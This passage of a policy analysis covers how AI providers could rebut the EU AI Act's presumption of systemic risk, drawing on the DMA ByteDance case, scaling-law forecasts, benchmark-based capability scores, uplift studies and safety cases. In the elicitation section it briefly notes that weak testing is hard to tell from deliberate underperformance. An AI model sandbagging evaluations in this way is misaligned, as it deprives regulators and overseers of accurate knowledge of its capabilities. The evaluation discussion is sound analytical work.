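The dispute about ByteDance's finances shows how the burden of proof works in practice. The company had never reached €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover, so the presumption that it had a significant impact on the EU market rested on its market value. ByteDance argued that this value came mainly from its business in China. According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, the court found that the Commission had been wrong to treat the low EU turnover as irrelevant, because it could in principle help show that a company had only a limited presence in the EU. But ByteDance had not produced evidence that anything stopped it from using its Chinese wealth to strengthen its position in Europe, and this counted against it despite the Commission's mistake.

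The court also refused to consider rebuttal evidence that a company had not first submitted to the Commission, so companies need to present all their rebuttal evidence during the administrative procedure.

### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which held a hearing on 12 May 2026. ByteDance argued there that Article 3(5) sets a demanding test for escaping designation outright and an easier one for obtaining an investigation, because a company seeking an investigation is attacking only the presumption. The Commission replied that there is one standard and that the company bears the burden throughout, even during an investigation.

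Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed on 15 October that it dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard but restated it more concretely. A company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling" and free of obvious weaknesses. Biondi agreed with ByteDance that the Commission must open an investigation before rejecting arguments that meet this standard, even though Article 3(5) provides that it "may" open one.

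The court had asked Biondi to address only some of ByteDance's arguments, and his opinion does not bind the court. The court has not yet ruled, so the meaning of "manifestly" is not settled even under the DMA.

More broadly, Schrepel complains that the standard has almost no history. He searched a collection of 1,061 EU judgments and found "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the judgment under appeal. He contrasts the standard with the ordinary rules against abuse of a dominant position, under which the authority must prove an infringement and a company may bring new evidence to court. He accepts that the difference is deliberate. Still, the Commission imported into the AI Act a test whose content comes from very few decisions, all of them about online platforms.

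### Do the guidelines require more than the AI Act?

The Commission's guidelines probably require clearer evidence than Article 52 of the AI Act does. Their word "manifestly" suggests that the Commission should be able to see the force of a provider's argument without much further inquiry, but an argument can be well substantiated without making the answer obvious. Lawmakers copied much of Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act into Article 52 but left out the sentences containing "manifestly". A provider could reasonably argue that they did so on purpose, and that the Commission cannot restore those sentences through guidelines, which explain the law but cannot add conditions to it.

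The Commission can reasonably argue that the phrase explains what "sufficiently substantiated" means in the DMA, and that the same words naturally have the same meaning in a later regulation with a similar structure. The General Court also based its high standard partly on "exceptionally", which does appear in Article 52.

The Court of Justice may reject that second point on appeal. According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" here "unfortunate", though he kept the standard. If the Court of Justice agrees that the word has little to do with the standard of proof, the high standard in the DMA will have to rest more on "manifestly", and the AI Act would lack the word that justifies that standard.

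In another respect, the guidelines are more generous to providers than the Act. Article 52(2) requires the provider to demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risks, whereas the guidelines require it only to call the presumption into question. ByteDance relied on a similar distinction at its hearing. Suppose Larch's provider shows that only one in ten models trained with 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP now matches the leaders. This seriously undermines the inference from compute to capabilities, but it does not demonstrate that Larch itself falls short of the leaders. The provider might therefore succeed under the wording of the guidelines and fail under that of the Act.

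The Commission is unlikely to have intended this. It probably took the phrase from the DMA because it was familiar, without considering how it would work as a final test. A cautious provider should assume that it must clearly show both that the presumption is unreliable for its model and that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. A provider that did this and still lost because its evidence was not "manifest" enough would have a good reason to go to court, since the judges would apply the Act and not the guidelines.

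Whether the standard should be high is a separate question from what the text requires. One way to approach it is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model belongs outside the class, R the cost of wrongly releasing a model that belongs inside, and K the cost of wrongly keeping one that doesn't. Accepting the provider's arguments is the better choice if

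p × K > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (R + K).

If wrongly releasing a model from the class is as harmful as wrongly keeping it there, the provider should win whenever its claim is more likely true than not. If a wrongful release is four times as harmful, the provider should have to show that its claim is more than 80 percent likely to be true, and Larch, at 70 percent, would stay in the class.

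R could be very large for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, and a large R favours a high standard. But the Commission can reverse an acceptance based on wrong information, and it can designate the model under Annex XIII. Both powers reduce R if the Commission discovers the mistake in time. Neither the Act nor the guidelines express the standard as a number, and the General Court did not put a number on "a high degree of plausibility" either.

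### Where the comparison with the DMA fails

A company can measure its platform's turnover and count its users, though the Marketplace case shows that the parties may disagree about who is a business user. That dispute was about an existing service with years of records. Larch's provider, by contrast, has to file its arguments before training begins, when it can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

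Suppose the provider forecasts that Larch will score 60 percent on a benchmark where the leading models score 70 percent. Such forecasts have had a typical error (a standard deviation) of 8 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Larch has about an 89 percent chance of scoring below 70. After training, the provider measures a score of 60 percent with a standard deviation of only 2 points, which raises the chance that Larch's true score is below 70 to over 99.9 percent. The gap is 10 points in both cases, but a provider that has to notify early may fail to meet a high standard simply because its model does not exist yet. The calculation also assumes that one benchmark measures capability perfectly, which no benchmark does.

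The rule about late evidence would make this worse if the courts applied it to the AI Act. In Biondi's view, a company must submit all its rebuttal material with its notification. Article 52(2) also uses the words "with its notification". If they have the same effect there, the Commission could refuse to consider the measured results that Larch's provider hoped to send in reply to the draft rejection.

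The provider could draw a strong counterargument from *ByteDance* itself. The General Court refused to read the list in recital 23 in a way that would have made a rebuttable presumption irrebuttable in practice. A rule that required notification before training, set a high standard of proof and excluded everything learned from the finished model would come close to having that effect. The provider's right to be heard before a rejection also has little value if the provider may only repeat its forecasts. A sensible compromise would be to admit test results that support an argument the provider had already made in its notification, and to keep the strict rule for entirely new arguments.

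Article 52 of the AI Act also has no investigation phase. Under the DMA, the Commission can spend several months investigating a serious but incomplete case, and five of the twelve successful rebuttals took that route. Without it, the Commission would have had to either accept those five rebuttals on evidence it considered incomplete or designate services that it later concluded were not important gateways. It faces that choice under the AI Act, because its guidelines use the DMA's test for opening an investigation to decide the whole case.

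The Commission could reduce the problem without a change in the law. Article 52 sets no deadline, so the Commission has time to ask questions, request further test results or consult outside experts. EU institutions also have a general duty to examine the relevant facts carefully and impartially. But a provider cannot demand a formal investigation or a decision by a set date. Under the DMA, by contrast, the Commission has 45 working days to decide whether to designate a platform or investigate further.

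A platform company also has no gatekeeper obligations while the Commission considers its rebuttal, and it has six months to comply after a designation, as the European Commission's *Commission receives notifications from Apple under the Digital Markets Act* (2025) notes. Meta, designated in September 2023, had until 7 March 2024. An AI provider's duties apply while the Commission decides, so a longer investigation would burden it much more than a platform company, unless the Commission suspended some of those duties in the meantime.

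The two laws also differ in which facts a company may rely on. A platform can point to "the circumstances in which" its service operates, which is how Edge could benefit from the popularity of other browsers. An AI provider must base its case on the model's "specific characteristics". This makes little difference to an argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because that argument already compares the model with others. It matters more for an argument that rests on circumstances, like the one about licensing Larch to only three hospitals. The success of similar arguments under the DMA would not help the provider much.

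## What evidence could show that a model above the threshold is not dangerous?

Benchmark results can show fairly reliably that a finished model trails the leading ones. Showing that a model cannot help anyone cause serious harm is much harder, because a poor test result may only mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full capabilities. Before training, a company can only forecast what the model will be able to do.

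### Forecasting loss

A company that plans a large training run usually trains a series of much smaller models first and extends the trend. The most widely used scaling law predicts a model's loss L, which is its average error in predicting the next token:

L = E + A / P^a + B / D^b.

P and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The company estimates the other five values from its small models. E is the error that remains no matter how large the model is, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

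With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, the formula gives Larch, which has 150 billion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, a loss of 1.84. Doubling the training data would lower it to 1.82. Larch's developer would have to fit its own constants, because the constants depend on the data. Neither figure would help the Commission much, because a loss of 1.84 does not show whether a model can find flaws in software, and competitors measure their losses on different text.

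Even a loss forecast requires careful experiments on small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts at each step. They could not fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size. With 64 combinations, the trend was clear but predicted larger models poorly. It was accurate only with 256.

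Larger models needed less careful tuning. About 8 percent of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. A provider that files a forecast should therefore say how thoroughly it tuned its small models, because careless tuning could bias the trend in either direction.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

The Commission is more interested in benchmark scores, and researchers can now forecast some of these quite well. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple formula connects training compute C with the share Q of questions a model answers correctly:

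−ln Q = A / C^α.

They fitted A and α separately for each benchmark, using runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. On twelve benchmarks, the predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average. The largest miss was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

Suppose Larch's developer trains two trial models with 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and they score 40 and 50 percent on a benchmark. The formula then predicts 60 percent for Larch at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the larger trial model had scored 52 percent, the prediction would have been 64 percent, so a two-point error in one trial shifts the forecast by almost four points.

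Larch would also use 14 times as much compute as the larger trial model, about twice the ratio that Krajewski and colleagues tested. To stay within their tested range, the developer would need a trial run of about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15 percent of Larch's compute. The largest runs by Krajewski and colleagues used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/250 of the EU threshold.

Other methods have given similar results. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance grouped benchmark questions by how models' performance on them improved with compute, forecast performance on the groups that improved steadily, and used those forecasts to estimate the score on the full benchmark. They report an average error of 1.55 percent on eight benchmarks for a model with 70 billion parameters.

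A provider could also look at what other companies have achieved with similar compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 5,000 existing evaluations and tested more than 2,000 further models. For each amount of pre-training compute, it estimated a score that only 2 percent of models exceed, even after fine-tuning. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from older models held for the next generation. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limit. Such data could show that models with Larch's compute rarely reach the leaders' scores, but the provider would still have to explain why Larch is not one of the exceptions.

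### Why single tasks are harder to forecast

Forecasts of a single ability are much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, as models grew, performance got worse, improved and then declined, varied erratically, showed no trend, or suddenly improved a lot after a long stretch without progress.

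Sudden improvement in larger models is the most serious problem for a safety claim, because results from small models don't predict it. Small differences in method also affected the results. On a test of common-sense questions, performance followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another's.

Better prediction methods may reduce the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a trained neural network and achieved an average error of about 2 points on 66 tasks, 44 percent lower than a standard method. But the error could still be large on the one task that matters. Many dangerous tasks are also so difficult that small models fail them completely, so their scores give no trend to extrapolate to larger models.

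This would have been awkward for developers under SB 1047, which let them exempt an untrained model only if they expected lower performance on all relevant benchmarks. Suppose there were twelve such benchmarks, and Alder's developer forecast a score 5 points below the comparison model's on each, with a typical error of 4 points. The developer could honestly expect a lower score on each benchmark, but if the errors were independent, the chance that Alder would score lower on all twelve would be only about 26 percent.

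### A capability score for finished models

Once a model exists, the provider can measure its benchmark scores directly, but someone must decide which benchmarks to count and how to combine them. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggests a method. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

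The researchers tested 33 models on four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with ten options on many academic subjects
- GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of five levels in a collection of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of short programming problems

A model that does well on one of these usually does well on the others, so the four results partly repeat the same information. Principal component analysis is a statistical method that condenses such results by finding the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models.

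The researchers first subtracted each benchmark's average score and divided by its spread, so that a benchmark would not dominate just because its scores varied more. The best weighted sum then accounted for 69 percent of the variation among the models, and they interpreted it as a measure of general capability. The next best accounted for 18 percent. Rearranged so that a provider can enter its scores directly, as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula is

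Score = 2.60m + 3.27g + 2.30t + 1.98h − 5.25,

where m, g, t and h are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval.

A score of 0 is the average of the 33 models, and perfect results on all four benchmarks would give 4.90. The researchers set an illustrative cutoff for high-impact capabilities at 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but left the choice of reference model to the regulator.

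To save money, they also proposed a three-step screen, again with illustrative figures:

1. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. Testing stops for those that score below 40 and 45 percent respectively.
3. The provider runs the other benchmarks and calculates the full score.

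The third step would also include parts of SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. The formula omits both because the worked example used only the first four benchmarks.

Take two invented models, Birch and Willow. Both pass the first two steps of the screen, Willow only narrowly.

| | Birch's result | Contribution | Willow's result | Contribution |
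|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 1.72 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.45 | 1.47 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.85 | 1.68 |
| Constant | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| **Score** | | **1.16** | | **0.67** |

Birch is above the line and Willow is below it, so only Willow's provider could use the score to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

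The screen can give a different result from the full score. A model with 64 percent on MMLU-Pro, 50 on GPQA-diamond, 60 on MATH-level-5 and 88 on HumanEval would stop at the first step, although its full score of 1.17 is slightly higher than Birch's. A regulator using the method would need to set the early limits low enough to avoid this.

Compute and measured capability can classify a model differently, as two models in the study show. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold, but the model scored only 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, but its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. This estimate uses the 6 × P × D formula and counts only the 37 billion parameters that the model uses for each token. With GPT-4o as the reference, the score would have helped Meta contest the presumption and given the Commission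 a reason to consider designating DeepSeek's model.

### Measurement error

If Birch had scored six points lower on GPQA-diamond, its total would have been 0.97, just below the line. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so six points is about twelve questions.

A small set of questions gives an imprecise result even if the provider runs the test correctly. If the 198 questions are a random sample of all the questions the benchmark might have contained, a score of 45 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Combining this with the corresponding errors for the other three benchmarks gives a standard error of about 0.13 for Birch's total. That total is 0.17 above the line, so there is roughly a 91 percent chance that Birch's true score is above the line. Willow's total is 0.32 below the line, and there is about a 99 percent chance that its true score is below the line.

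These figures assume that errors are independent and normally distributed and that the line is exact, although GPT-4o's score also contains errors. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs of GPQA-diamond, which reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers but does not add questions.

The researchers tested their method by adding random errors, typically of 5 points, to every benchmark result. The order of the 33 models changed little, so they concluded that the method was robust enough for practical use. That is reasonable for the ranking as a whole, but errors of that size are a problem for a provider near the cutoff. They would typically move its model's total by about 0.26, and Mistral Large, the model just below GPT-4o, trailed it by only 0.05.

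The published formula gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98 instead of 0.99 because its weights are rounded. A provider whose model matched GPT-4o on every benchmark could therefore use the formula to claim that the model fell below the line. A regulator should publish the weights to more decimal places and treat results close to the line as inconclusive.

The largest errors in the study came from how the researchers ran the tests. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models available in early 2025, had the third-lowest score of all 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview, which is almost certainly a mistake. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their data as a proof of concept with known failures and specifically mention R1. For a real rebuttal, the Commission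 would need the model's full answers as well as its scores, because a few minutes spent reading R1's answers would have shown that they were being cut off.

### How the benchmarks and the reference model have aged

The researchers would retire a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its maximum. They thought HumanEval might have reached that stage by May 2025 and expected MMLU-Pro to do so soon. In their tests, OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 97 percent on HumanEval and 95 percent on MATH-level-5.

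OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had also lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

GPT-4o is an even more dated choice. In their October 2025 study, Hobbhahn and colleagues chose it for an example set in February of that year and noted that by July, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. By late 2026, GPT-4o is more than two years old and several generations behind.

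Zhang and colleagues estimate that an open model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, can score 54 percent on MATH-level-5. GPT-4o scored 48 percent in Hobbhahn and colleagues' tests. The two groups ran the benchmark differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that matching GPT-4o's level in mathematics no longer requires anything close to 10^25 FLOP.

The researchers recommend updating the benchmarks, the line and the test instructions every six months. An update could reverse the result for a model that had not changed. If the regulator replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview, the line would rise from 0.99 to 2.79, and Birch, which scores 1.16, would be reclassified from having high-impact capabilities to being far behind the leaders.

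However, the provider could not always compare an old score with a new line. The averages, spreads and weights in the formula come from the table of tested models, so adding new models or benchmarks changes them. The provider would then need to recalculate Birch's score and, if the benchmarks had changed, test Birch again.

Old benchmarks can still show that a model is weak. If a model released in late 2026 scores 45 percent on GPQA-diamond in a competent test, it is clearly not among the most advanced. A score of 95 percent is much weaker evidence of where the model ranks, because a leading model and one a year behind might both achieve it. A provider whose model is only moderately behind therefore needs newer, harder tests to show the gap.

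The regulator also has to decide how many models count as "the most advanced". Erben and colleagues recommended using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If a provider has to show that its model is less capable than the twentieth-best model, rather than the best, the model must be much further behind the best one to qualify.

### Why trailing the leaders does not make a model harmless

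A model keeps its abilities when newer models surpass it. One that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2025 can still do so in 2027, even if fifty newer models are better at it.

The leading models of 2025 were already close to capability levels that worried their developers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could not clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's safety policy treated that ability as a danger level, and the company had been able to rule it out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give such help, but it added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

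A new model in 2027 could rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk even if an equally capable earlier model could not, if the leading models have improved by then. Early drafts of SB 1047 would not have exempted a model just because it was less capable than the newest ones.

Evidence that a model trails the leading models becomes stronger as those models improve. But a finding that the model cannot do something dangerous becomes less reliable over time, because people find better ways to use the model, connect it to new tools and share methods for fine-tuning it.

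A model with a low general score can also be strong in a particular area. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 88 percent on MATH-level-5, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude did better on MMLU-Pro. None of the four benchmarks in the formula tests whether a model can help with a weapon or an attack on a power grid, and Hobbhahn and colleagues caution that coding benchmarks would not be effective for assessing biological capabilities.

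### Dangerous-capability tests

Tests for dangerous capabilities usually begin with questions, because these are cheap to run and easy to repeat. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent.

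A low score on a test like this would be good evidence that a model lacks useful knowledge, if the testers ran it properly. A high score is harder to interpret, because making a virus also takes materials, equipment and manual skill. Researchers therefore run uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with access to AI models and with only the internet.

Two studies from early 2026 got very different results on how much models help novices with biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study by the research organisation Active Site, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. About 5 percent of the group with models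 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 7 percent of the group without.

The laboratory study is good evidence against a dramatic effect on novices, but a provider could not use it to prove that models of that generation were harmless. So few people succeeded that the difference between the groups amounted to about one person. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the study's combined estimate for a typical task ranged from a modest disadvantage to more than double the success rate. A smaller effect on novices therefore remains possible. The study also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might be better at using a model's advice.

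A test that a model fails every time also leaves some doubt. Suppose testers ask Alder to break into a simulated network 60 times and it never succeeds. If its true success rate were 5 percent, it would still fail all 60 attempts about 5 percent of the time, so the testers cannot confidently claim that the rate is much lower. An attacker can easily automate repeated attempts, and at a 5 percent success rate, 20 independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success.

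### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. They may rewrite the instructions, let the model reason for longer, give it tools, or choose the best of several attempts. Every result depends on this effort. DeepSeek-R1's score shows that even an unsuitable token limit can make a result badly wrong.

How much elicitation a provider needs depends on what it is trying to prove. For the capability score, Hobbhahn and colleagues ask only for ordinary tools, such as a way to run commands and edit code, because they want to compare models under equal conditions. The ranking may still be right even if every model performs somewhat below its best. A provider claiming that a model cannot do something dangerous needs more thorough elicitation, because a single user who finds a better method can disprove the claim.

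Testers should try at least as hard as a capable attacker would. In the computer-based uplift study, models working alone often outperformed novices who were using them, so a study of novices can underestimate how much the same model would help a more skilful user.

Testers can't try everything, so a sensible filing would also report how performance changed as they gave the model more reasoning time, more attempts and better tools. If the success rate rises from 0 to 2 to 6 percent as the budget doubles twice, 6 percent is clearly not the model's limit. If the rate stays at zero through several large increases, the claim that the model is not dangerous is more credible, although someone may still find a method the testers did not try.

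The provider has an interest in weak elicitation, which can be hard to distinguish from deliberate underperformance. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that if the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods the provider claims to have used, the regulator's results should take precedence. This rule is easy to apply to a fixed set of questions, but it is less useful for tests in which a model works with tools over many steps, because small differences in the setup can greatly change the result.

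### Later fine-tuning

Testing only the released version of a model is not enough if other people can train it further. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models too.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the gain from fine-tuning depends on the ability tested. On MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, models fresh from pre-training already scored close to the best fine-tuned models with the same compute. They scored far below them in mathematics and in following instructions. By analogy, a model that has never learned specialised facts about pathogens might need a lot of new data, whereas a model that plans poorly might improve substantially with better training.

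OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They let it browse the web while training on tasks related to creating biological threats, and they trained it to solve hacking challenges with coding tools.

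The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. Its biological capability was only slightly greater than that of other open models. SB 1047 called for this kind of evidence when it required developers to consider fine-tuning by outside experts. The evidence is also stronger than a test of the released model, because the developer tried to prove itself wrong. But the conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's judgement about o3, and other people may later have better data or methods.

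Another approach is to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and their performance in other fields did not suffer. But they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, so connecting a model to a search engine could fill part of the gap.

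The experiment also used little retraining by the standards of a large model. Training Larch on 300 million tokens would take 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $190 of chip time at the optimistic price that Heim and Koessler used. Larch's provider could cite the experiment to support filtering, but would need to test Larch itself against attackers with much larger budgets.

### Arguments from inability

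A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes one type, the "inability" argument, which claims that the AI is not capable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting. This type suits an exemption from regulation because it does not rely on safeguards.

In *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. The developer first describes how the model could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping an inexperienced attacker disable critical infrastructure. For each kind of help, it chooses simpler tasks that a model would have to master first. It then shows that the model fails these tasks even after thorough attempts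 to elicit its best performance.

Applied to Alder, the argument might run as follows:

1. To attack a power grid successfully, an inexperienced user would need Alder to find a way into the control network.
2. A model that can do this could also break into a much easier simulated network.
3. Alder failed to break into the simulated network despite extensive elicitation and expert fine-tuning.
4. Alder therefore could not provide the help that the user needs.

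Critics can challenge any of the first three steps. The developer may have overlooked another way to cause the damage, such as writing convincing messages that persuade an employee to reveal a password. The simulated network may be harder to break into than some real ones, in which case the model's failure proves little. Or the testers may have missed a technique that would have worked. The first objection is the hardest to answer, because no number of tests that the model fails can show that the list of possible attacks is complete.

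The argument works best for models that are clearly weak. If Alder cannot complete even the early stages of the easy task, an omission or a slightly better technique is unlikely to change the conclusion. As models improve, they start to pass the simple tests, and developers have to replace these with harder, more realistic ones, which cost more and produce less certain results. Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 fits this pattern, as does OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to apply its strongest biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

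It may be easier to show that a model is not dangerous if it is above the compute threshold but well behind the leading models. Its provider could compare it with a stronger model that has already shown no dangerous capabilities in demanding tests, including hostile fine-tuning. As with the Code's "similarly safe" status, the comparison should cover each kind of harm separately and would be hard to make with a competitor's model.

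Independent testing would make any of these arguments more convincing. Article 52 does not require it for a rebuttal, but the AI Office is developing requirements for outside evaluators of systemic-risk models. It presented its proposals to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from the provider's management, finances and operations. The Commission could use the same criteria to decide how much weight to give an outside evaluation in a rebuttal.

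## Which models have reason to use the EU exit, and has any done so?

There is no public record of a provider contesting a model's systemic-risk classification. Dozens of models are above the threshold and many of their providers would have a reasonable case, but providers of the older models probably don't have to notify the Commission about them before August 2027.

### How many models are above the threshold

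The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development. It lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it thinks fell short but cannot rule out. The newest models on the list are from mid-2025, so the total is certainly higher now.

Companies announced four of the 33 models in 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra), 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. GPT-4 took roughly twice the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold.

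| Epoch AI's estimate | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 | Inflection-2, Claude 3 Opus |
| 2 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4.5 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Grok-3 |
| No figure, but probably above 10^25 | 8 | o3, Veo 3 |

Many of these figures are rough. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models. For many of the others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, so it wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. Epoch labels ten of the 33 entries "speculative", which in its wider database means an estimate could be off by a factor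 of up to 30 in either direction.

Providers know their own compute, so they can settle some of these cases without a rebuttal. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Epoch still listed the model at 10^25 FLOP because it assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2. If the lower figure is correct, Inflection-2.5 is below the threshold and the presumption does not apply.

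Epoch also counts models from anywhere in the world, while the AI Act covers only those on the EU market. The presumption could therefore affect fewer models than Epoch counted, even though the count is more than a year old.

### Older models

A provider can gain a case for using the exit as its model ages. GPT-4 was the most capable model available when OpenAI released it in March 2023, so OpenAI could not have credibly argued that it lacked high-impact capabilities. By late 2026 it is several generations behind, and OpenAI could make that argument with ordinary benchmark results.

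OpenAI has had little reason to make that argument yet, because the Act gives older models until 2 August 2027 to comply. Companies announced all 33 models on Epoch's list before the cut-off of 2 August 2025, so any that were also available in the EU by then have the later deadline. The extra time probably covers notification, in which case a provider that withdraws an old model before the deadline doesn't have to file anything.

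Providers of leading models released since August 2025 are in a worse position. They had to notify while their models were still among the best, and the Act gives them no express right to a reassessment when the models fall behind.

### Compute-heavy models with ordinary results

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Epoch estimates that it took the same amount of compute to train as GPT-4o, though the GPT-4o estimate is much less certain. Llama scored well below GPT-4o in the tests by Hobbhahn and colleagues, so if both estimates are about right, Meta used as much compute as OpenAI to train a clearly weaker model.

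The Commission's guidelines make such a case harder than it should be, because Llama's large margin over the threshold counts against it. Yet a model that needed a great deal of compute to reach ordinary results is the best example of compute failing as a proxy for capability. If Meta filed, it would help to explain why the model needed so much compute, for instance because its training method was less efficient than its competitors'.

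If Meta used the exit successfully, it would be free of the four systemic-risk duties. Llama would still not qualify for the relief for open-source models, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

The companies most likely to need the exit now are probably less prominent than Meta. Epoch estimates that six models from Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Huawei, the Chinese company Zhipu and the Saudi oil company Aramco were trained with between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a similar model released after August 2025 would get no extra time to comply, and the model would be even further behind the leaders than those six were. Many companies outside the leading group can afford a training run of this size.

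### Video models

Some models are strong in one medium and useless for most other tasks. Epoch found only three such models above 10^25 FLOP, all video generators: OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. It also looked for image, audio, biology and game-playing models above that threshold and found none.

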